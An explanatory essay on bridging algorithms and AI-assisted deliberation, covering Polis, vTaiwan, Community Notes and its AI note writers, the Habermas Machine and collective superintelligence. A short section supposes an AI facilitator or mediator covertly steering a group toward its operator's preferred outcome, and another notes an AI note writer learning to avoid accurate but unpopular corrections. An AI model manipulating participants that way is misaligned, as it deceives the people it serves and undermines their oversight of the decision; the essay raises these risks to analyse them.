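The score is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree with a statement. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score can rise when support shifts from the larger group to the smaller one, even if most of the larger group no longer agrees. Suppose one group has 70 members, the other has 30, and 60 people in all support a statement. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.36. If 30 people in each group support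 it, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the score is 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest rate of support in any group as the score, so it would rank the first case higher.

A bigger weakness is that the score depends on how the software draws the groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, he got the same number of groups as Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. The software updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the order of events affects the outcome. Polis also can't return fewer than two groups, so a result of two is weak evidence that the public falls into two camps.

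Blair and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require fixed groups of voters. To rate a statement about cycle lanes, they split voters by their view on another statement, such as one about parking, and measure support for the cycle-lane statement on each side. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. In their tests, this score was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's.

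### Uber in Taiwan

In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December, according to Participedia, government minister Jaclyn Tsai asked volunteers at a hackathon to build a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. The volunteers, from a civic technology community called g0v, named it vTaiwan.

Its best-known case, in 2015, concerned UberX, a service in which private drivers carried paying passengers. The question on the original consultation page was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental companies. Participants were instructed there to begin their statements with "I feel", and the stated aim was to find views shared by different groups, not to count how many people held each view. According to *Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the data, Polis sorted participants into two groups, roughly for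 and against legalising Uber.

Both groups overwhelmingly supported some of the statements. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a translated account, reports that one statement had 95% support across all groups. That statement called on the government to use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve, so that drivers and riders would get the same quality of service as with Uber. In August 2015, Uber, one of its critics and a transport ministry official also took part in a consultation meeting, whose transcript is on archive.tw.

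The government then loosened its taxi rules. Shareable reports that taxis no longer had to be yellow and that high-end app-based services became legal, as long as they didn't undercut existing fares. But the dispute with Uber got worse. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million, and Fortune (2016) quoted Uber's complaint that the decision was rushed and made without consultation. FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) describes escalating sanctions. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that the transport ministry was still preparing an amendment that would probably remove Uber's main advantages, and that it wanted Uber to join the ministry's taxi programme if the company was to keep operating as before.

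The consultation found real agreement, and the government acted on some of it. But people on both sides could want better taxis and still disagree about whether private drivers should be allowed to compete with them. A bridging score draws attention to what people agree on, which may not be what the dispute is about.

### Why vTaiwan declined

Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* says that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action, and that it had about 200,000 users at its peak, around 1% of the population. Audrey Tang, a g0v participant who became Taiwan's digital minister, co-wrote this account. "Legislative action" is also a generous measure, since it would presumably include the Uber case, even though Uber and the government were still fighting years later.

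Participation in vTaiwan fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which interrupted face-to-face meetings. Plurality also attributes the decline to the amount of volunteer work, the platform's narrow focus, and the government having no duty to respond. A related government platform, Join, requires officials to respond to proposals with enough support. It handles a wider range of issues, such as when high schools should start in the morning, and still averages 11,000 visitors a day. The comparison suggests that a guaranteed response matters more to participants than a consensus score, though Join is also simpler to use. The vTaiwan community is still active. It now uses AI tools to save its volunteers time on analysis and reporting, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

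### A million votes in Bowling Green

Reading thousands of statements is much of the work in a large consultation, and language models can do it quickly. Warren County, Kentucky, expects its population to roughly double by 2050. In early 2025 it used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted for the area's future. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the statements by topic and summarised where people agreed and disagreed.

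By Jigsaw's count, nearly 8,000 people took part in about a month, equal to roughly a tenth of the city's population. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, an average of about 130 per person. More than half the ideas had at least 80% agreement, which Jigsaw and local leaders presented as a sign that residents had a lot in common.

That figure should be compared with the baseline in Gelauff's collection, where 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. People tend to submit ideas they expect others to like, and agreeing that a town should have more medical specialists or walking trails requires no sacrifice. A list of popular wishes is useful to planners, but it doesn't show what residents would give up to pay for them.

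The Bowling Green conversation was large for a town, but Polis has hosted a larger one. In the biggest one in Gelauff's collection, 33,547 supporters of Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, voted in 2018 on what the movement should stand for. After Bowling Green, Jigsaw worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, on a conversation about freedom and equality. It included people from every US congressional district but had fewer participants than Bowling Green's.

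### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, lets volunteers on X write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

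The software doesn't ask the volunteers about their politics. It infers each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, by finding the values that best fit this equation:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The rater's term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The product at the end is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's own term is whatever support remains after accounting for all this, and in the version that X first published it had to reach 0.40 for the note to appear. (X has since added further models and checks.)

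Suppose the general mean is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Two notes have 100 ratings each:

| | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Bridging note | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% | −0.05 | 0.45 |

For the one-sided note, the equation gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which fits the ratings exactly. This note has more support overall than the second one, but nearly all of it comes from a shared viewpoint, so X doesn't show it. The second note clears the threshold. Another thousand supporters from the first camp would not help the one-sided note, because the equation already predicts that they will like it.

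If only the first camp has rated a note, the equation can't separate quality from viewpoint. A rating of 1 leaves 0.6 to explain, and any split of that 0.6 between the two would fit. To choose one, the software penalises large values, and the original version penalised the note's own term five times as heavily as its viewpoint. The split with the smallest penalty is then 0.1 for the note's own term and 0.5 for viewpoint, so the note stays hidden until someone from the other camp supports it.

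### What the notes achieve

Notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted them. In a further study, 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

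The benefit depends heavily on timing. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%. Someone has to notice the post and write a note, and then about ten people have to rate the note before it can appear. Most never appear. Among notes by human writers that get enough ratings to judge, about 10% are rated helpful and 9% unhelpful, and the rest stay in between. Requiring agreement across viewpoints keeps partisan notes off X, but it also leaves many misleading posts without a visible note.

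### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues (2025), proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division of labour in September 2025, when it let the public connect AI writers to the system. A new AI writer first has to pass checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on the percentage of its notes that are helpful minus the percentage that are unhelpful. A writer scoring 10% can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% can submit up to 500.

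The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses the language model Grok. One program predicts which posts could receive a helpful note, two versions of Grok research and draft notes, and several filters reject weak drafts. After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed.

Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product. They found that in June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of helpful notes a day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, though other changes over the year may have contributed.

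An outside test had more mixed results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer. Of its notes, 13% were rated helpful, compared with 18% of human notes, and 1.1% were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.1%. The AI writer had to submit later, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises. It still had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers, presumably because a few prolific and skilled people raise the human average.

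Of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues infer from the first figure that volunteers saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some of these volunteers might have written a good note themselves if the AI hadn't written one first, so we can't tell from the 42% how many of those posts would have had none without AI.

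X also trains the Community Writer on what volunteers have found helpful before. This should teach it to be clear and cite sources, but also to avoid corrections that one side resents, even accurate ones. Human writers face the same incentive, but a single AI system that writes half the visible notes can spread one habit or blind spot across the whole site. Since February 2026, X has let volunteers suggest changes to Grok's drafts instead of only rejecting them, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

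### Principles for an AI model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list. For the experiment, about 1,000 US adults, chosen to resemble the population, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on how an AI system should behave.

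The organisers turned statements with broad support in both opinion groups into a second constitution. Huang and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that about half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own, and that it put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. They trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. The experiment showed that a company can turn a public consultation into a working model without making it less capable. However, it involved only Americans and small research models, and the organisers still had to choose, merge and reword the statements.

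Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment for it. OpenAI funded several projects on democratic input in 2023, including one in which vTaiwan and the research institute Chatham House held events on AI ethics. In 2025 OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people in different countries to judge model answers and used the results to revise parts of its published rules. In all these cases the company decided which suggestions to adopt and, as with vTaiwan, nothing obliged it to follow the public's answers or explain why it hadn't.

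### Who takes part?

People usually volunteer for online consultations, and those who do may be younger, better educated or angrier than everyone else. Civic organisations that spoke to the researchers for *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) named representation as one of their main difficulties.

Supporters can reply that a bridging score gives each group equal weight, whatever its size, so a side that sends ten times as many people does little to raise its favourite statements. This protects small groups only if they take part. Suppose a town near Pickering asked about flood defences and only two groups joined, both made up of townspeople. A plan to flood farmland with 80% support in each group would score 0.64, beating a compromise with 60% support in each, which would score 0.36. If farmers had joined as a third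 group, with 10% support for the plan and 60% for the compromise, the scores would have been 0.064 and 0.216, and the compromise would have won.

Organisers can invite a representative sample, as Anthropic did, or combine an open consultation with a smaller body. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants alongside its national climate assembly. Both options cost more than publishing a link, but when it is easy to identify who would lose from a decision, the organiser should at least make sure those people take part.

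### Is the agreement real?

Statements that nearly everyone supports are often vague. Participants also vote on each statement separately, so the same person can agree that the town needs both lower taxes and a new swimming pool. More broadly, *Computing Consensus* criticizes the technologists behind such tools for promoting a particular idea of what democracy is.

Polis's design adds to the problem. Its usual formula for choosing which statement to show next favours those that people have agreed with. Other things being equal, a statement that all ten voters agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one that all ten disagreed with. A bug switched this off between March 2025 and July 2026. The software also automatically records people as agreeing with any statement they submit, even if they wrote it just to see how others would react.

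Bland agreement still has some value, because it can show opponents that they share a goal and narrow what they have to argue about. Bridging needn't produce vague statements, though. In Community Notes, a note has to address the claim in a particular post. Organisers of a consultation can make agreement more specific by writing statements that include a cost, such as "I would pay £50 a year more in tax for a new pool". Unlike AI mediators that write new statements for a group, Polis can rank only what people submit, so if no participant proposes a workable compromise, a platitude will get the best score.

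### Can organised groups game the score?

Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so one person can take part several times. This is more dangerous than in an ordinary poll because Polis multiplies the groups' rates. Suppose two real groups each support one statement at 60% and another at 30%, giving scores of 0.36 and 0.09. Activists then create enough false participants to form a third group, which supports the first statement at 5% and the second at 95%. The scores become 0.018 and 0.086, so the statement that only 30% of real participants support now scores higher.

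A secure login makes this attack much harder, but it also discourages casual participants. Community Notes has a different defence, because new supporters add little to a note's score if they share the viewpoint of its existing supporters. To cheat, a group would have to rate notes as its opponents do until it appeared to share their viewpoint, then switch when an important note came up. In the meantime, its ratings would help notes it disliked. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, which helps outsiders spot coordinated behaviour but also helps attackers plan it.

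Organisers have more influence over a Polis conversation than most attackers could gain. In the median conversation Gelauff studied, they wrote 23 statements before anyone voted. Across all conversations, they rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted, although the share was much lower in a typical conversation. Participants don't find out whether the organiser accepted their statements. Some of the rejected statements were surely duplicates or abuse, but the public can't check this unless the organiser publishes them with reasons.

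## Can AI improve a group's deliberation?

Deliberation requires more of a group than voting on statements in Polis. Members have to tell each other what they know and use what they hear, and groups are often bad at both.

### What everyone already knows

Suppose three councillors have to choose between two sites for a flood storage pond. Mill Lane has three advantages, which all the councillors know. Hill Farm has six, but each councillor knows only two of them, with no overlap. If every advantage counts equally, Hill Farm is twice as good. But each councillor knows of three advantages for Mill Lane and only two for Hill Farm.

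All three would vote for Mill Lane, and an average of their scores would favour it too. Changing the voting rule wouldn't help, because everyone has reached the same wrong answer. Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have studied such problems since Garold Stasser and William Titus's experiments in 1985.

Discussion could reveal the better site, but it also favours widely known facts. If each councillor has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, the meeting would hear about 2.4 advantages of each site, so Hill Farm would look no better than Mill Lane. In real groups, people also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, some members say very little, and the group often settles on an early favourite.

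### Two experiments with AI facilitators

A professional facilitator can draw out quiet members and keep track of the arguments, but usually charges $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the job. The study put 281 groups of five strangers into online chats and gave them ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each group had ten facts about each city, but each member saw only some of them. With good facts counted as +1 and bad ones as −1, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 on the full list, but on each member's own list Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

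Some groups had no facilitator, and some only saw a message telling them to share what they knew. In others, an extra participant or the model GPT-4o acted as facilitator. Neither had access to the facts about the cities. The model posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It often called on people by name, which the human facilitators did much less.

| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Facts discussed favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
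|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator discussed about three more of the 30 facts than groups without one, but they didn't make better decisions. The differences in the last two columns could have been due to chance. Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron, but only about half that many chose it. The groups' choices were more strongly associated with facts about Myloria, the initial favourite, than with facts about Eldoron.

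A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Every member knew the same four qualities of each candidate, plus two that nobody else in the group knew. After each member's message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus, and it intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private assistant.

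Without AI, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups, or 33%. With either kind of AI help, they did so in 26 of 46, or 57%. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't give people the answer. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3 of the best candidate's six private qualities on average, compared with 1.7 without AI. Private assistants didn't significantly increase this number, although groups using them spent less time repeating what everyone knew.

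Part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members already favoured the right candidate, persuading the third was enough for the group to count as correct.

Still, the AI clearly helped these groups, though their task was probably easier for an AI to help with. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the members had a reason to share what they knew, whereas everyone choosing a city started out with facts that favoured Myloria. Córdova and colleagues had also told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, while people choosing a city had to decide how much humidity or friendly residents mattered. The newer experiment also used a later model,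 smaller groups and an AI that argued against early agreement. Nobody has yet tested these differences separately. The discouraging result from the city task is more relevant to a committee whose members all arrive with the same favourite.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Many deliberations, such as disputes over policy, have no best candidate to find. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for such disputes built by a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

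About five participants each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other directly. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, that combine these opinions in different ways. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes. It uses the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other one head to head, if there is one. Suppose five residents are divided over a storage pond:

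| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Build it | Build it if farmers get compensation | Don't build it |
| Two | Don't build it | Build it if farmers get compensation | Build it |
| One | Build it if farmers get compensation | Build it | Don't build it |

The compromise beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though only one resident ranks it first. The method also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model wrote all the drafts.

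Equal votes alone don't protect a minority. If a third resident moved "build it" to the top, that statement would win both contests 3–2. The minority would then need a draft that at least one of those three preferred to "build it".

The participants then rank a selection of statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the previous winner, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original and revised winners. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

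### Did people find common ground?

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform. In one experiment, 75 groups each included a person who had received some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups couldn't send them critiques, so this isn't evidence that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. The machine's practical advantage is that it writes statements in seconds.

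The critiques helped. Participants in three main groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, participants also preferred revisions based on the critiques to new statements written without them.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 4–1 scores 60 percentage points and one split 3–2 scores 20. After mediation the score rose by about 8 points on average, roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

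In 75 comparison groups, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement didn't change. They didn't hold a conversation, so the experiment can't show how the machine compares with an ordinary discussion. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, people's views seemed to converge in a similar way. This suggests much of the benefit may come from having a mediator collect private opinions and propose a text, rather than from using AI.

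The team also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. They discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

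### Later systems

The assembly was a replication by the machine's own developers, and later work has tended to build on the machine rather than repeat the experiment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up article by members of the team, identifies the simulated election as the part that contributed most to producing popular statements, so anyone who just pastes opinions into a chatbot and asks for a compromise is leaving out an important step. The original paper also found some evidence that the specially trained system outperformed a larger, newer model given only instructions.

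Other projects have worked on the conversations themselves. De Liddo and colleagues describe BCause, which turns a meeting transcript into a map of arguments that people can continue online. Their other system, DemocraticReflection, collects an audience's reactions during a live event and feeds them back into the experts' discussion.

*Habermolt* (2026) treats human attention as the main limit. Even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The system it describes has AI representatives deliberate for them instead. This would let far more people be represented, but it gives up much of what deliberation is for, since a resident whose representative hears a farmer's objection hasn't heard it herself.

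### One statement or five?

A single statement can be the wrong goal when people deeply disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents the different opinions in a population. In a list of five, each statement should represent a fifth of the people. Unlike Polis, this method can write new statements.

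Fish and colleagues guarantee a property called balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, there must be a way to assign n/k people (rounded up or down) to each statement so that no group is neglected. A group of at least n/k people is neglected if they would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below it.

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people with a shared view qualify for the guarantee, which is met if at least one of them gets a good enough statement. Larger groups get more protection. If 45 people would all rate the same statement "excellent", at most 19 of them can be left with something worse, because 20 would break the guarantee.

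In each round of the procedure, the model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is highest. The procedure matches that statement with the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside and repeats with the rest.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all have rated some statement "excellent" but all ended up with something worse. When the first of them was matched, all 20 were still available, so the procedure could have picked that statement, whose 20th-best rating was at least "excellent". The statement it did pick must have had a 20th-best rating at least as high, so everyone matched in that round rated it "excellent" or better. That includes the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

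The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. The larger the mistakes, the larger and worse treated a group can be without violating the guarantee. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view should then take up nine tenths of the text.

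In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents and produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but would allow it in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest ratings. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

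The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and simply asked for five statements. By the same measure, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented by that list. The elaborate method did slightly better, but the difference is small for a sample of 100. Its main advantage is that an organiser can check the result against a stated rule. In this pilot, the largest group with a common complaint had five members under the elaborate method and nine under the simple request, both well below 20.

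### Many small conversations at once

Conversation works best among about four to seven people. In larger groups, each person gets less time to speak and waits longer for a turn. Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a method from the company Unanimous AI, divides a large group into small chat rooms and puts an AI agent in each. The agent summarises what people in its room are saying and passes important points to agents in other rooms, which add them to the conversation there. The agents aren't supposed to add information of their own. The software estimates how strongly people support each answer and selects the one with the most support.

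The company's best-known experiment used Raven's matrices, an IQ test in which people identify the missing piece of a visual pattern. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, report that people working alone got 45.7% of the questions right, while groups of about 35 on the company's platform got 80.5%. They converted this into an IQ by giving the average individual 100 and adding 15 points for each standard deviation above that:

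100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

No individual in the comparison sample scored as high as the average group. But even a simple vote would give a group an advantage over single people, so the researchers simulated one. They randomly sorted individual answers into small groups, took the most popular answer in each, and then took the most popular of those. The simulated crowd got 64.1% right. A direct vote of all 35 might have done better, because choosing a winner in each small group first discards information about the other votes.

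It is also unclear how much the AI agents contributed, because people on the platform could explain a pattern to the four others in their room, while people in the simulated crowd never spoke to each other. To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers needed a third set of groups, with the same small rooms but no agents carrying messages between rooms.

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports that the group's estimate using the platform was off by 12%, compared with 25% for the combined survey answers and 55% for the average individual. But the test used only one jar, so the group's estimate may have been close by luck.

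Rosenberg also describes ten weekly contests in which 25 baseball fans chose fantasy teams together, with extra AI agents supplying statistics. They finished in the 73rd percentile on average, but there was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the conversations or the statistics helped. Two other trials found that people wrote 30% and 51% more on the platform than in a single chat room, which isn't surprising given that the single room held 25 or 48 people.

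Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the method. Three of the IQ study's four authors work there, as do all three of the gumball study's authors. The basic idea is sensible because small rooms let several ideas develop before one takes over. Independent researchers would have to compare connected and unconnected rooms on many questions to find out whether the agents add anything.

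### Could the mediator steer the group?

Whoever drafts the text that everyone votes on has considerable influence, even without a vote. If five of the 32 drafts would be about equally popular, the operator could always pick the one closest to their own opinion, and the participants might never notice.

Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of this in the citizens' assembly. They measured whether each group's statements leaned towards one side of the group's range of opinions, then checked whether people moved towards that side. They found no significant relationship. The changes also didn't clearly favour one political camp, since support rose both for easier asylum and for encouraging national pride, though the evidence for the second rise was weaker. These results are reassuring about the system they tested, but the test could have missed a small effect and can't rule out deliberate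 manipulation by a future operator.

An AI that leaves the drafting to people can still influence them. In the hiring experiment, a facilitator that didn't know the answer increased the share of groups that chose correctly by 24 percentage points. A facilitator told to favour the wrong candidate might be just as effective, for instance by raising objections only when the group agreed on someone else, though the experiment didn't test this. The risk is greater with private assistants, because members can't see what each other's assistants have said. Organisers could reduce the risk by using a shared facilitator and publishing its instructions and messages. If the AI drafts statements, they could also publish the rejected drafts and let participants add their own.

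### What happens to dissent?

A summary that most people like can leave out the point that matters most to a few. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Tessler and colleagues measured how close each statement was to either side by converting the texts into numbers. The first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29%, and the statements revised after critiques gave them about 36%. The critiques therefore helped the minority, though support for the majority's position still grew more often than support for the minority's.

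This measures a statement's overall position but not whether it includes a particular reason. Suppose three residents want a storage pond and two oppose it, one because it would take farmland and the other because she thinks the dam could fail. A statement that supports the pond "with fair compensation for farmers" could take the right position between the two sides without mentioning the dam. Outside judges who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

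The second model, which predicts people's rankings, could also treat people unequally. The follow-up article points out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Their simulated votes would then be less accurate than everyone else's.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that endorsement alone is too weak a measure of good deliberation, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. It also cites Volpe's criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. That is true, but rewarding endorsement does not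 specifically protect an awkward objection that only one person cares about. An organiser could require every statement to include a list of unresolved objections, each linked to the participant's original text.

### Would people accept the result?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and many still endorsed them. In the city experiment, groups with an AI facilitator were as satisfied with their discussions as the other groups. But these people had all agreed to take part in research, and their decisions would not affect their lives.

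*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Participants responded to the idea without seeing what an AI mediator produces, so some might change their minds after trying one.

Their reluctance matters even if the mediator works perfectly. Suppose 40% of a town's residents are sceptical of AI and half as likely as the others to accept an invitation. They would make up only 25% of the assembly. If they also differed from their neighbours on the issue, the assembly would misrepresent the town's views. Organisers could invite more sceptics or offer a version with a human mediator.

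Even an accurate and fair AI could leave participants with fewer chances to build relationships. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic participation. Participants using the Habermas Machine write to a computer instead of each other, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this may sacrifice the chance to build relationships. At Pickering, residents and researchers met for a year. The researchers could have emailed the residents a computer model, but the meetings may have helped the residents trust it.

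Fish and colleagues suggest a final check for important decisions. After the AI produces its list of statements, participants would vote on them alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the AI's list only if the votes revealed no neglected group. Otherwise, they could run the process again or choose a list based on the statements people had voted on.

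## Could networked people reach superintelligence without AGI?

The methods described so far have brought groups useful but limited gains, such as fewer wrong diagnoses or better forecasts. Some people think connecting human minds could make groups so capable that nobody would need to build AGI.

### What Bostrom meant

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but hundreds or thousands of times faster. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that people in practice can't have, however long they try. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. To reduce flooding in England, a speed superintelligence might design Pickering's flood defences in a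 second, a quality one might find a solution that no engineer would think of, and a collective one might study every stream in the country at once.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is hard to meet because today's organisations are among the systems a superintelligence must outperform. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, uses the word more loosely. He says corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, 2025). In that sense networked people reached superintelligence long ago, but this doesn't help us decide whether they could replace AGI.

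Bostrom thought three things limit a group's intelligence: its members' abilities, the difficulty of communicating, and organisational problems such as status games and people hiding bad news. Writing and printing made communication easier, and he suggested that subsidised prediction markets and better software for deliberation could help further. *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that such improvements are already happening gradually. Bostrom expected them to matter sooner than biological enhancement but to improve a narrower range of abilities. He thought networks might become weakly superintelligent in the long run, but were more likely to help people solve other problems faster, including how to build AI.

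### The case for connecting people

Louis Rosenberg, who founded Unanimous AI, argues in VentureBeat that connecting people is a safer route to superintelligence. AI companies try to instil human values in their systems, but he doubts that anyone can predict how well this will work in the long term. He thinks a system made of people would keep human values as it became more capable, because people already have them. He points out that fish and bees make good decisions in groups without a leader, and that people also have the advantage of language.

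The safety argument doesn't depend on how well his platform works. If a plan would flood someone's farm, she can object before the group carries it out, whereas an AI system acting alone might never hear from her. Weyl similarly argues that digital systems become dangerous when separated from people because they lose this kind of feedback.

But a group made up of people won't necessarily behave well. Armies and criminal gangs consist entirely of people, and a company can cause harm that few of its employees would choose. A connected group also has only the values of its members, who may not care about outsiders affected by its decisions.

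Rosenberg's evidence that such groups could become superintelligent is weak. In 2016 a reporter challenged him to predict the Kentucky Derby, and his group correctly picked the first four horses in order, at odds of 540 to 1. He concedes that luck played a part, and successes like this get far more publicity than failures. His group in the gumball experiment also beat ChatGPT, whose estimate was off by 42%, but the experiment used only one jar, and better models have long been available.

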